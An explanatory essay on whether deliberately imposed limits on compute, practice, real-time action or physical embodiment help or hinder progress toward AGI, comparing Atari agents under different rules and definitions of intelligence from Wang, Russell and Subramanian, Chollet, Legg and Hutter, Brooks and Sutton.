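# Do deliberately imposed constraints help or hinder progress toward artificial general intelligence?

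## Kinds of limits and kinds of progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can learn and do the wide range of tasks people can. For about a decade, researchers have pursued it mainly by building larger models and using more data and computing power. Some, however, deliberately limit their work by capping a system's computing power or data, making it act while the world around it keeps changing, or giving it a physical body.

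Supporters of deliberate limits say they direct research toward abilities that current systems lack and make progress easier to measure. Critics say limits slow discovery, and that a laboratory should first reach a result using all its resources and then find ways to use fewer. Others think the effect depends on what a limit restricts and how far the research has come when the limit takes effect.

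### The basic terms

Compute means both calculation and the chips that perform it. Developers use it to train models, to run trained models (called inference), and to conduct experiments, the many smaller runs that test ideas. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns patterns from an enormous general collection of text, images or audio before developers adapt it to a task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

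Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. Developers use it to refine language models after pretraining, and researchers also use it to train programs from scratch to play games or control robots. A benchmark is a standard test that scores systems on a fixed set of tasks so that people can compare them.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. In December 2026 the leading ones come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

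Whether such a model is close to AGI depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues define AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score systems against it as a percentage, using tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The score weights ten abilities equally, including speed, so a system that thinks well but slowly loses points. Motor skill and touch are not counted, so lacking a body doesn't lower the score. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria, likewise reports the view that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required for generality. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable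 Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition confined to cognitive tasks is not really general, since it leaves out abilities such as locomotion. A robot body is therefore an optional restriction if AGI is defined by cognitive tasks alone, but part of the goal if the definition includes physical ones.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) identifies a further gap in the term "human-level", which doesn't specify how many resources a system may use. A program might match a person at some task after practising it for many human lifetimes, and the term doesn't settle whether that counts. Much of the argument over caps is about this question.

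### Where a limit applies, and who sets it

A constraint is a restriction that someone chose to impose. A cap is a constraint stated as a number. Some constraints apply to the system: its memory, the speed at which it must respond, or the body through which it senses and acts. Some apply to the test, whose rules may limit each entrant's money, actions or hours. Others apply to the research effort and restrict a team's budget, chips or methods. A constraint on one of these does not limit the others. For example, a contest can cap what an entrant spends on each question without limiting what the entrant spent on training beforehand.

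It also matters who sets the limit. Researchers who limit themselves can drop the limit when it stops being useful. A contest organiser's limit applies to every entrant, which makes their results comparable, but not to anyone outside the contest. Governments also limit research, mostly for reasons that have little to do with improving it. Bengio and colleagues note that pretraining is particularly sensitive to policies on access to computing resources and training data. If a team that did not choose such a policy finds a more efficient method under it, that is evidence that scarcity can prompt invention, but weaker evidence that a team with free access would gain by giving some of it up.

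A constraint takes something away from a learner, whereas a built-in assumption about the task gives it knowledge it would otherwise have had to learn. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) used both. It describes DQN, a program that learned 49 games for the Atari 2600 home console from the pixels on the screen, the score and the number of available actions. As a constraint, the researchers withheld what each action did and the Atari-specific knowledge on which earlier programs had relied. But they also built DQN around a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture, a design that assumes neighbouring pixels are related. This assumption was useful, since performance dropped when they disabled the network. Even without the withheld knowledge, DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of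 the 49 games.

The distinction affects how to read the "bitter lesson", an argument that the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton published in 2019. Bakshi (2026) summarises it in *What General Intelligence Requires* as the claim that computation has reliably driven progress and hand-crafted assumptions have not. This counts against building knowledge in, but not by itself against capping the amount of practice or making a program play through a camera. Sutton himself co-authored a project that does the latter. Still, a team that allows its program very little data has more reason to build in what the program cannot learn.

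Bakshi's title uses "constraint" in another sense, for properties that any general intelligence would need, such as a connection between its symbols and the things they stand for. No one imposes these requirements or can remove them.

### Atari games under three sets of rules

DQN's successors are useful for comparing kinds of limits because researchers have trained them on the same games under very different rules. Most use the Arcade Learning Environment, software that imitates the console on an ordinary computer. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed how much research groups differed in the way they tested on it. The paper proposed a revised version with a restriction called "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action instead of the one just chosen.

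When nobody limits the amount of play, practice takes only compute. The game waits while the program (the "agent") chooses an action, then moves on as fast as the hardware allows. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to score above the human average on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, then reworked it into an agent called MEME, which passed the same mark on all 57 games in 390 million frames, about 75 days of play. Critics of limits recommend this order, in which researchers first get a result with whatever resources it takes and then find a way to use fewer.

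A cap reverses the procedure by fixing the amount of practice and letting the score vary. Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced the usual cap for Atari in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), where they compared agents after 100,000 steps in each game. A step lasts four frames, so the cap is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues explain in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) that this is close to the two hours of practice a professional games tester had before setting the human scores. The cap tests sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill.

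Schwarzer and colleagues' agent, BBF, roughly matched in two hours of play what DQN had achieved in 256, partly because it trained more on each step. DQN adjusted its network on replayed experience once every four steps of play, while BBF made eight adjustments per step. That much repetition tends to make a network fit its earliest experience too closely, so BBF also resets part of its network at intervals. Averaged over the middle half of its results on 26 games, BBF scored above the human level, although in 2023 no agent had reached that level on all 26 within two hours.

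The cap on practice doesn't limit compute, so researchers use more of it. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF-sized networks together and averaged their estimates of how good each action was. On a scale where 1 is average human performance, the group of five scored 0.96 and BBF alone 0.84, at about eight times the chip-hours. Enlarging BBF to a similar total size gave a score of 0.72 at fourteen times the chip-hours. The gain was modest, and the group beat BBF on only 15 of the 26 games. The team also ran every agent with two adjustments per step instead of BBF's best setting of eight, because it lacked the compute for more. This setting reflects a shortage of compute rather than a deliberate constraint, and it explains why BBF scores below 1 in this comparison.

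Under real-time rules, the game keeps running while the agent chooses its action. *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), a summary by the Canadian institute Amii of a talk by the video-game programmer John Carmack, reports his complaint that AI research is too comfortable in "turn-based" simulations. It also describes his alternative, a robot that watches a real Atari console through a camera and works a joystick. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that replaces the console with a small computer imitating it but keeps the camera and joystick. About 165 milliseconds pass between a picture and the response to it, not counting the time a large network would need to choose an action. The agent learned all six games the team tried, with five and a half hours of play on each. Unlike the step cap, real-time rules limit compute, because an agent that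 deliberates for longer acts on an older picture and has to fit its learning between one frame and the next.

### Two meanings of "help"

People who say that a limit helps may mean that it lets researchers find new methods or reach new abilities sooner, or that it shows more clearly how good a given method is. A limit can do one of these while hindering the other.

The case for clearer measurement owes much to the AI researcher François Chollet. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) restates his point that a benchmark score measures skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data even if the system has no general reasoning ability. If one Atari agent has practised for 41 years and another for two hours, we cannot tell from their scores alone which is the better learner. An equal cap removes that ambiguity only for the resource it limits. The agents that Feigenbaum and colleagues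 compared had equal practice but very unequal compute, and the plain BBF had by far the highest score per chip-hour.

MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* covers a competition in which companies train a model to a set quality, such as 75.9% accuracy at classifying images, as fast as they can. Its closed division requires every entrant to use the same model and the same optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, so that differences in time reflect the hardware and software framework. Its open division allows any machine learning approach that reaches the target, to encourage faster models and optimisers. An entrant who has invented a better optimiser can therefore use it only in the open division.

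The Atari step cap is a less clear case. Kapturowski and colleagues grant that testing on a limited budget has led to important progress, but they object that it rewards work on games where exploration is easy, and that some games may be impossible to learn from scratch in two hours. The 26 games in the capped benchmark do leave out those that demand advanced exploration or memory. Schwarzer and colleagues partly answer this objection. They tried BBF on the other 29 games in the 55-game suite they used, which proved considerably harder, and found that BBF's design choices generally mattered even more there. The methods found under the cap were therefore not specific to the 26 games. But this result doesn't address the research that nobody attempted because the cap made it look hopeless. Faster discovery is harder to establish than clearer measurement because it requires a comparison with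 work that was never done.

Physical hardware can have the opposite drawback. Working in real time with a physical body may aid discovery, but it makes measurement less precise. Javed and colleagues found that the same trained agent scored lower on a second robot built to the same design.

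## The view that limits are part of what intelligence means

Researchers who cap an Atari agent's practice, or make it play through a camera, use the limit as a tool and could drop it. Some theorists instead hold that intelligence is the ability to cope with limits, so a theory of an agent with unlimited time, memory and knowledge is not a theory of intelligence. If they are right, researchers could get steadily better at approximating such an agent without getting closer to AGI. Other theorists define intelligence by success alone, regardless of the resources used.

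### Adapting with too little

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, takes the strictest position. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while its knowledge and resources are insufficient. This condition has three parts. The system is finite, with limited storage and processing capacity. It works in real time, meaning new tasks can arrive at any moment and each has a deadline or loses value with delay. It is also open, meaning it cannot refuse a task because of its content, even if the task is beyond its current skills or new information contradicts its beliefs.

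"Insufficient" is a stronger word than "limited". The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon proposed "bounded rationality", the idea that people decide with limited time and information. Wang points out that a bounded system can always have enough resources if it accepts only the tasks it can handle. A pocket calculator has very little memory, but enough for every sum it accepts. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book, Wang gives the example of a full disk. To save another file, the user has to decide what to delete, because the computer doesn't manage the shortage itself. A program that needs three seconds to solve a problem gives its user nothing after two seconds and nothing better after seven.

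Wang defines adaptation as the attempt to adapt, whether or not it succeeds. A system that adjusts sensibly to its past has still behaved intelligently if the future turns out to be different. Wang treats a fixed ability, however impressive, as the opposite of intelligence, so most ordinary software has no intelligence by this definition. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, as we do when we call an animal or a human expert intelligent.

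Wang has built the idea into a program called NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), which has no fixed procedure for each kind of problem. It divides its time among tasks by priority and combines small steps of inference as it goes. It may answer the same question differently at different times because its beliefs and workload change. Wang reports that forgetting, and several of the reasoning errors psychologists find in people, emerge from this design without anyone programming them in.

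### The best program for a given machine

Classical economics describes a perfectly rational agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected payoff given what it knows. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), object that no such agent can exist except in trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time. Requiring only that the agent eventually find the best action doesn't help much, since a chess program could meet that standard and still take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Requiring the agent to choose the best amount of thinking for each decision isn't enough either, because making that choice also takes thinking.

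Their solution is to look for the best program instead of the best action. A program is "bounded optimal" if it satisfies

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $M$ is a particular machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that can run on it, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments the program may face, each with a probability. $V$ is the average payoff that program $l$ earns when it runs on that machine in those environments, including the effects of any delays. The definition of perfect rationality has the same form, but its maximum ranges over every possible rule for turning perceptions into actions, including rules that no program on the machine could carry out in time.

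Which program is best depends on the time available as well as on the task. Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a machine that must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. In one example, an agent has three procedures, which take two, five and seven seconds and give decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With unlimited time, the seven-second procedure is best. With a six-second deadline, the five-second one is best. If the deadline falls at random within the first ten seconds, the seven-second procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, for an average value of 0.21, while the five-second one finishes half the time and averages 0.25. Russell and Subramanian also construct programs that meet a looser standard of optimality under any time constraint, so the designer doesn't always need to know the deadline in advance.

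### Limits as an explanation of the human mind

Cognitive scientists came to a similar view by asking why the human mind is the way it is. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, listed constraints that a theory of the mind must satisfy all at once. The mind it describes must, for example, act in real time in a rich and detailed environment, use vast amounts of knowledge, learn from experience, and be something a brain could implement. Many designs satisfy any one of these constraints, so Newell hoped that requiring all of them would narrow the choice.

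John Laird and Robert Wray applied this approach to machines in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (2010). They described the conditions a general agent would face, including a changing environment, novel tasks and limited computing resources, and derived requirements from them, such as the ability to learn continually while acting.

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist Tom Griffiths explains features of human intelligence as responses to human limits. People have short lives, so they must learn from few examples. They have one brain each, so they break problems into parts. They can't copy their thoughts directly into another head, so they pass on knowledge through culture. This is a good account of why human intelligence takes the form it does, but it gives less guidance about machines, which can get thousands of years'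 worth of practice, add processors, and copy everything they have learned to other machines. If human limits explain the form of human intelligence, systems with different limits may well develop a different form.

### Skill relative to experience

François Chollet's definition concerns information rather than time. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that built-in knowledge, like extra training data, can raise skill at a known task without making the system better at adapting to something new. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

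Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system over a chosen range of tasks is

$$I = \underset{T}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on solving it. $C$ is a course of practice that leads the system to a solution, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course. The central idea is in the fraction, where $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, $P$ is priors (what the system knows at the start) and $E$ is experience.

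The definitions of priors, experience and generalisation difficulty come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Priors are the share of the shortest program for solving the task that the system's starting state already supplies. Experience is the sum of what each new piece of practice data could contribute to the rest of that program, given what the system has learned by then. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing given both the starting system and the shortest program that handles the practice examples perfectly. If the program for the practice examples also passes the test, the difficulty is zero and so is the score.

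Suppose two learners start with priors of 0.1 and reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.5, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.4. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives about 1.7 for the quick learner and 1.0 for the slow one. Only data that is relevant and new to the learner counts as experience, so repeats that teach a quick learner nothing don't lower its score. A cap of 100,000 Atari steps is therefore a rough stand-in for a limit on experience, since one step may carry a lot of information and the next none.

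The formula has no term for calculation, waiting time or energy. Chollet acknowledges this and suggests that others could add such terms. The organisers of ARC, the puzzle benchmark that Chollet introduced in the same paper, have since begun to measure computing cost as well, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026). In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker grants that learning efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broader notion reduces to it.

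### A measure with no term for cost

The best-known definition without limits comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and make this precise as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent $\pi$ is a rule that takes everything observed so far and returns the next action. Each environment $\mu$ responds with an observation and a reward, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward there, which never exceeds 1. $E$ now stands for all environments of this kind that a computer could simulate. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers infinitely many environments, and each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the simple ones count most.

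Breadth matters a lot under this measure. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low because chess is a single environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter devised, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment that its experience hasn't ruled out, giving more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, partly because no program can calculate $K$ in general. Chollet's formula has the same problem because it uses the same kind of quantity.

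Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited computation is an unavoidable part of reality, the definition doesn't need to mention it. If it isn't, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that we wouldn't call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They accept that even an absurdly large table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it performed well in enough environments.

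The rat example shows that we give no bonus for a small brain, but not that we ignore time. Most people would hesitate to call a player brilliant if each move took a century. Wang knows of no intelligence test without an explicit or implicit time limit. A defender of the measure could answer that examiners set time limits for convenience, although examiners also tend to treat speed as informative.

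Later work has tried to make the measure usable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that nobody can apply the original directly to real agents, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) discusses agents with a fixed amount of computation per action. Legg and Hutter themselves suggest replacing $K$ with a measure that also counts running time, but this would be the running time of the environments, not of the agent.

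### Two chess players

The differences are easier to see in an example with two programs that can only play chess and run on the same ordinary computer. One examines every line of play to the end of the game before it moves, however long that takes. The other looks ahead for one minute and then plays the best move it has found. In this example, the exhaustive program would score more points if there were no clock.

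| Definition | Exhaustive search | One minute per move |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Very low, but slightly higher | Very low |
| Bounded optimality, for tournament chess | Loses every game on time | Higher |
| Adaptation with insufficient resources | Not intelligent | Not intelligent unless it learns and accepts new tasks |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Close to zero | Close to zero |

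Under Legg and Hutter's measure, the exhaustive program scores higher than the one-minute program, even with a chess clock in the environment. Their formula treats an agent as a rule that turns a history into an action, and applying the rule takes no time. In Russell and Subramanian's formula, a program has to run on a machine, so thinking uses up time on the clock. The one-minute program therefore ranks higher, unless the computer is fast enough to finish the search. The one-minute program is probably not bounded optimal, though, since a program that spent less time on easy moves and more on hard ones would probably do better.

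Wang doesn't consider evaluating every possibility and picking the best an intelligent way to solve a problem. The timed program meets its deadlines, but it still falls short of his standard because its skill is fixed and it accepts only one kind of task. The time limit makes no difference to Chollet's measure. The programmers supplied the rules and the search method, so the priors are large and there is almost nothing left to generalise. A program that learned passable chess from a handful of games could score higher on his measure than either program, even if it lost to them.

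Only bounded optimality makes computing time decisive here. The view that intelligence involves limits therefore combines two claims, one about limited information and one about limited computation, and researchers who agree on one may disagree on the other. Legg and Hutter note that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from past data, because a slow learner misses rewards. They could therefore agree with Chollet that two hours of Atari practice reveals more than 41 years, while disagreeing with Wang and with Russell and Subramanian about limits on computation.

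### From a definition to a research strategy

Even if an AGI must work with too little time and knowledge, it doesn't follow that the people who build it should. Russell and Subramanian's formula restricts the program to what machine $M$ can run, but it doesn't restrict how designers find that program. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any of $2^{2^{26}}$ programs, and finding the best chess player among them could take a far larger computer. A laboratory could accept their definition and still spend as much as it liked on experiments.

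Defining intelligence in terms of limits also doesn't determine how tight those limits should be. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), a recent restatement of the view, ties intelligence to finite energy, time and memory. Every physical computer has these limits, from a phone to the largest data centre, so the definition gives no reason to prefer two hours of practice to two hundred. Wang's stronger requirement is that a system face tasks and deadlines its designers didn't foresee, which doesn't call for a small budget either. A data centre that faces these is under more of the relevant pressure than a calculator that doesn't.

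Basing a research strategy on this definition requires the further claim that methods developed without limits are poor starting points for working within them. Many early AI researchers assumed the opposite. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, thought it should first establish what programs could do in principle and deal with practice afterwards. Russell and Subramanian think McCarthy was probably right about the early stages. But they doubt that starting with a program that eventually gives the right answer, and then speeding it up, will lead to something close to the best program for a real machine. They describe this as a belief they have not proved.

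Legg and Hutter use an analogy to randomness to defend starting from the ideal. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they had defined it as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore recommend defining intelligence in its strongest form and then improving the tests. They call it a key goal of AI to find the algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation, but they don't make efficiency part of the concept of intelligence.

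In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang replies that every theory involves idealisation, but a theory that leaves out a defining feature of its subject loses its relevance. Wang also denies that a system with limited resources must become more like the unlimited ideal as its resources grow. If that is right, AIXI is a poor guide even for AI developers who expect computers to keep getting larger.

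Game theory has an example of how limited agents can differ in kind from unlimited ones, not just perform worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, although both are better off if neither betrays than if both do. When unlimited reasoners play a known number of rounds, the only stable outcome is betrayal in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that players with limited memory can sustain almost complete cooperation. But the theorem holds only while the players' memory is small relative to the length of the game, so it supports Wang's view of agents under tight limits more than his view of what happens as resources grow.

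Work by Kapturowski and colleagues also gives some support to starting without limits, since they started from an unrestricted Atari agent and developed one that needed less play. The new agent still needed far more play than the two-hour cap allows.

Wang argues that a definition sets the goal of research and that some goals are better than others, without claiming that any definition is the correct one. Wang's tests for a definition, adapted from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, include closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, simplicity and fruitfulness. Wang admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's measure but questions its closeness to usage and its fruitfulness. The fruitfulness test is awkward for Wang's side, however, because the most capable general models came from developers who kept adding data and computing power, and nothing comparable has come from NARS. Wang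 would answer that solving more problems is a different goal from working out the principles of adaptation. That answer is consistent, but it means that each side judges fruitfulness by its own definition.

Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang has defined intelligence but not the field that studies it. A similar objection applies to Bakshi, who lists 23 properties that general intelligence requires and concludes that we must judge research programmes against the whole list. A programme can contribute one part of a solution and leave the rest to others.

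Chollet's case has the shortest step from definition to strategy, because the link between them is measurement. If a benchmark scores only skill, developers will take whatever shortcuts raise the score, as they did with chess. That is a good reason to control knowledge and practice in a test, but not to shrink a laboratory's budget. Chollet accepts that many definitions may be valid, and says he counts only efficiency with information because this is the most useful angle for advancing AI research at present. His definition therefore follows from a judgement about strategy, which needs support from evidence about research. He allows that such evidence could count against this judgement, since methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise more strongly, but holds that high scores from unlimited data could not demonstrate this.

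## The view that real time and physical bodies point research the right way

Chollet's measure covers what a system knows before a test and how much it practises. Another group of researchers restricts the conditions in which a system acts. They want the world to keep moving while the system decides, and some also want the system to have a physical body. They object to simulations that wait for the player, as the ordinary Atari software does, because the waiting hides the delay between seeing and acting. Researchers can also run many copies of such a simulation at once, restart it after every failure, and stop the learning before the test begins. A method that depends on these conveniences can score well, and its developers may not find out how much it depends on them until they try it elsewhere.

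### Brooks and the tidy test room

The roboticist Rodney Brooks set out the argument in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). AI programs of the time usually started from a description that a person had already reduced to a few symbols. One familiar problem involved a hungry person, a chair, and bananas out of reach. The program worked out a plan from facts such as "a person can stand on a chair", not from a photograph of the room. Brooks thought that most of the problem was picking out the chair and ignoring everything about it except that it would bear someone's weight, and that the researcher had solved this part before the program started.

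Brooks also objected to building a robot for a tidy test room first and for the ordinary world later. In a room with matt-painted walls and a few coloured blocks, an engineer can easily write a vision routine that accidentally depends on the paint. Routines that use its output then depend on the paint too, and so on through the whole system. The team has to rebuild every part when it moves the robot to an ordinary office. Brooks therefore wanted a complete robot at every stage, however simple, working among real furniture and real people.

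His own robots worked in layers. In one, the first layer used sonar to keep the robot from hitting things. The second made it wander, and the third picked out distant places and headed for them. All the layers ran at once, and each could work without the ones above it. The robot had no central model of its surroundings because it could always sense them again.

Brooks supported this order of work with the history of evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Since most of that time went into evolving the ability to move and sense well enough to survive, he reasoned that this must be the hard part, and that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once it is in place. Handling objects has indeed proved very hard for machines, but language and mathematics did not have to wait for it. Models that prove long-standing conjectures still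 struggle with physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher. A defender of Brooks can reply that these models learned from text written by people with bodies. That is true, but it implies that a machine can get much of the benefit of a body without having one.

### Football instead of chess

Hiroaki Kitano, a Japanese AI researcher, and several colleagues turned similar ideas into a contest. In "RoboCup: A Challenge Problem for AI" (1997), they proposed football between teams of robots as a successor to chess. The long-term goal was for humanoid robots to beat the human World Cup champions by the middle of the 21st century. They compared the two games on five points:

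| | Chess | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Static | Changing |
| Timing | Players take turns | Real time |
| Information | Complete | Incomplete |
| What the player senses | Symbols | Raw signals, such as camera images |
| Control | One central player | Spread across the team |

The first RoboCup took place in August 1997, three months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. A chess program can search for as long as its clock allows, because the position stays the same until it moves. In football, the ball and the other players keep moving while a player thinks, so a decision that takes an extra second may no longer fit the situation.

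RoboCup also had a league for simulated players, in which the software advanced the match every tenth of a second whether or not a player had sent a command. RoboCup's organisers thus treated real time and physical bodies as separate restrictions that a researcher could impose one at a time.

The contest produced useful technology. Raffaello D'Andrea, who led Cornell University's winning teams, went on to co-found Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots that Amazon bought in 2012. This supports using hard, public, physical contests to train engineers and develop ways of coordinating machines. It is weaker evidence that such contests advance AGI, since robot football contributed little to today's leading general models.

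### A world too large to learn in advance

Richard Sutton reached a related position by studying learning. He described it with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski in "The Alberta Plan for AI Research" (2022), which sets out a research programme in twelve steps. Amii, where Sutton is chief scientific advisor, summarises the aim as long-lived agents that learn to predict and control their sensory signals in a world vastly more complex than they are.

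The plan asks the agent to learn from ordinary experience, without prepared training sets, human labels or access to the inner workings of its environment. It treats every moment alike, so there is no separate training phase. Because the agent must respond at each step, its computing time is part of the problem. The plan starts with a simple learner that continually adjusts its predictions, and later steps add control and planning. It doesn't require a robot. It is consistent with Sutton's "bitter lesson" because it favours general methods that improve with more computation.

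In "The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence" (2024), Khurram Javed and Sutton give a reason for agents never to stop learning. They hypothesize that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its world, so it cannot perceive everything or store the right action for every situation. It therefore does better to use its limited capacity for the part of the world it is in now, and to change what it stores when it moves on. They argue that faster computers don't remove this need, because better sensors deliver more detail and the world contains other agents and computers that are growing too.

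Continued learning can help even if the world never changes. Suppose an agent predicts the temperature but can remember only one number, and it moves back and forth between a building at 10°C and one at 30°C. If it learns a single best value and then stops learning, it settles on 20°C and is always 10 degrees wrong. If it keeps moving its estimate halfway towards each new reading, it is up to 20 degrees wrong on entering a building, then 10, then 5, and soon almost exactly right. The second method has a smaller total error as long as each stay lasts at least four readings.

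An agent that could remember two numbers and tell the buildings apart would beat both without further learning. Javed and Sutton disagree with developers of large general models about how much of the world a model can hold in this way. The developers train a network with perhaps trillions of parameters on as much of the world's recorded experience as they can collect, and rely on it to hold enough for most situations it will meet. Javed and Sutton think the world will always be too big for a network to do this.

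### What happens while an agent decides

Reinforcement learning research usually assumes that the world stands still during a decision. The agent sees the state of the world at step $t$, written $s_t$, and picks an action $a_t$. The next state then depends on both:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $p$ gives the probability of each possible next state. The action always applies to the state the agent was looking at when it chose. In the physical world this is never quite true, because the world changes while the agent is choosing, so the action applies to a state the agent hasn't seen.

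One remedy is to shorten the delay by changing the order of operations, as Jaden Travnik, Kory Mathewson, Sutton and Pilarski did in "Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments" (2018). In SARSA, a common learning method, the agent observes the new state, chooses its next action, updates what it has learned, and only then acts. This order is harmless in a simulation that waits for the agent, but on a robot the update adds to the reaction time for no benefit. Their version acts as soon as it has chosen an action and learns afterwards. On two robot tasks, emergency stopping and preventing an impact, this cut the reaction time by about the length of the update.

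Reordering can't remove the time needed to choose, so Simon Ramstedt and Christopher Pal changed the definition of the state in "Real-Time Reinforcement Learning" (2019). They assumed that choosing takes one full step, during which the body carries out the previous choice. The agent's situation is then a pair, the state it sees and the action already under way:

$$x_t = (s_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad x_{t+1} = (s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

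The action $a_t$ has no effect on the next state. It becomes the new pending action and takes effect one step later.

The pending action matters because the best choice for the same picture can depend on it. Suppose a paddle in the game *Pong* moves one notch per command, and each command takes effect one step late. The picture shows the paddle one notch too low, and an "up" command is already pending. An agent that considers only the picture presses "up" again and overshoots the ball. An agent that also takes the pending command into account does nothing, and the paddle arrives in the right place. With a longer delay, the agent needs to take several pending commands into account, and the number of possible combinations multiplies. An Atari joystick has 18 actions, so two pending commands can combine in 324 ways.

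Ramstedt and Pal showed why existing algorithms that ignore this delay fall short, and built one that accounts for it. On simulated control tasks, it outperformed Soft Actor-Critic, a leading method, both with and without the delay. Because they tested it only in simulation, their result supports modelling real time in simulators but doesn't show that researchers need robots.

### Carmack's robot

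John Carmack wants AGI research to involve both real time and physical bodies. He founded Keen Technologies in 2022 to work on AGI and later partnered with Sutton. According to Amii's announcement, the two aimed to develop a genuine AI prototype by 2030. In the announcement, Carmack described the field as "awash in capital, compute, and data" but dominated by fashions that might hinder breakthroughs.

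Carmack's slides for his 2025 talk, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, list what the usual set-up conceals. He has the game run on its own schedule and call the agent, instead of having the agent call the game. He calls parallel copies of the game "a crutch", since a person gets only one stream of experience. He also sets language models aside, arguing that they can know everything without learning anything.

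Physical Atari, the joystick-playing robot that Carmack built with Javed, Sutton and others, applies these rules to a real machine. Javed and colleagues designed it to cost under $1,000, with three motors in a 3D-printed frame that move the stick and press the button. According to Carmack, reading the score from the screen was the trickiest part, so the final version displays the reward beside the game as square markers that the camera can read.

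Keeping the robots running took a good deal of engineering. Screws came loose, plastic gears wore out, and then the joystick wore out because the motors jerked it. The team switched to metal gears, smoothed the movements and added a reflex that cuts a motor's power for a thousandth of a second when its current spikes. After that, the robots ran for weeks. The learning experiments took about 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene.

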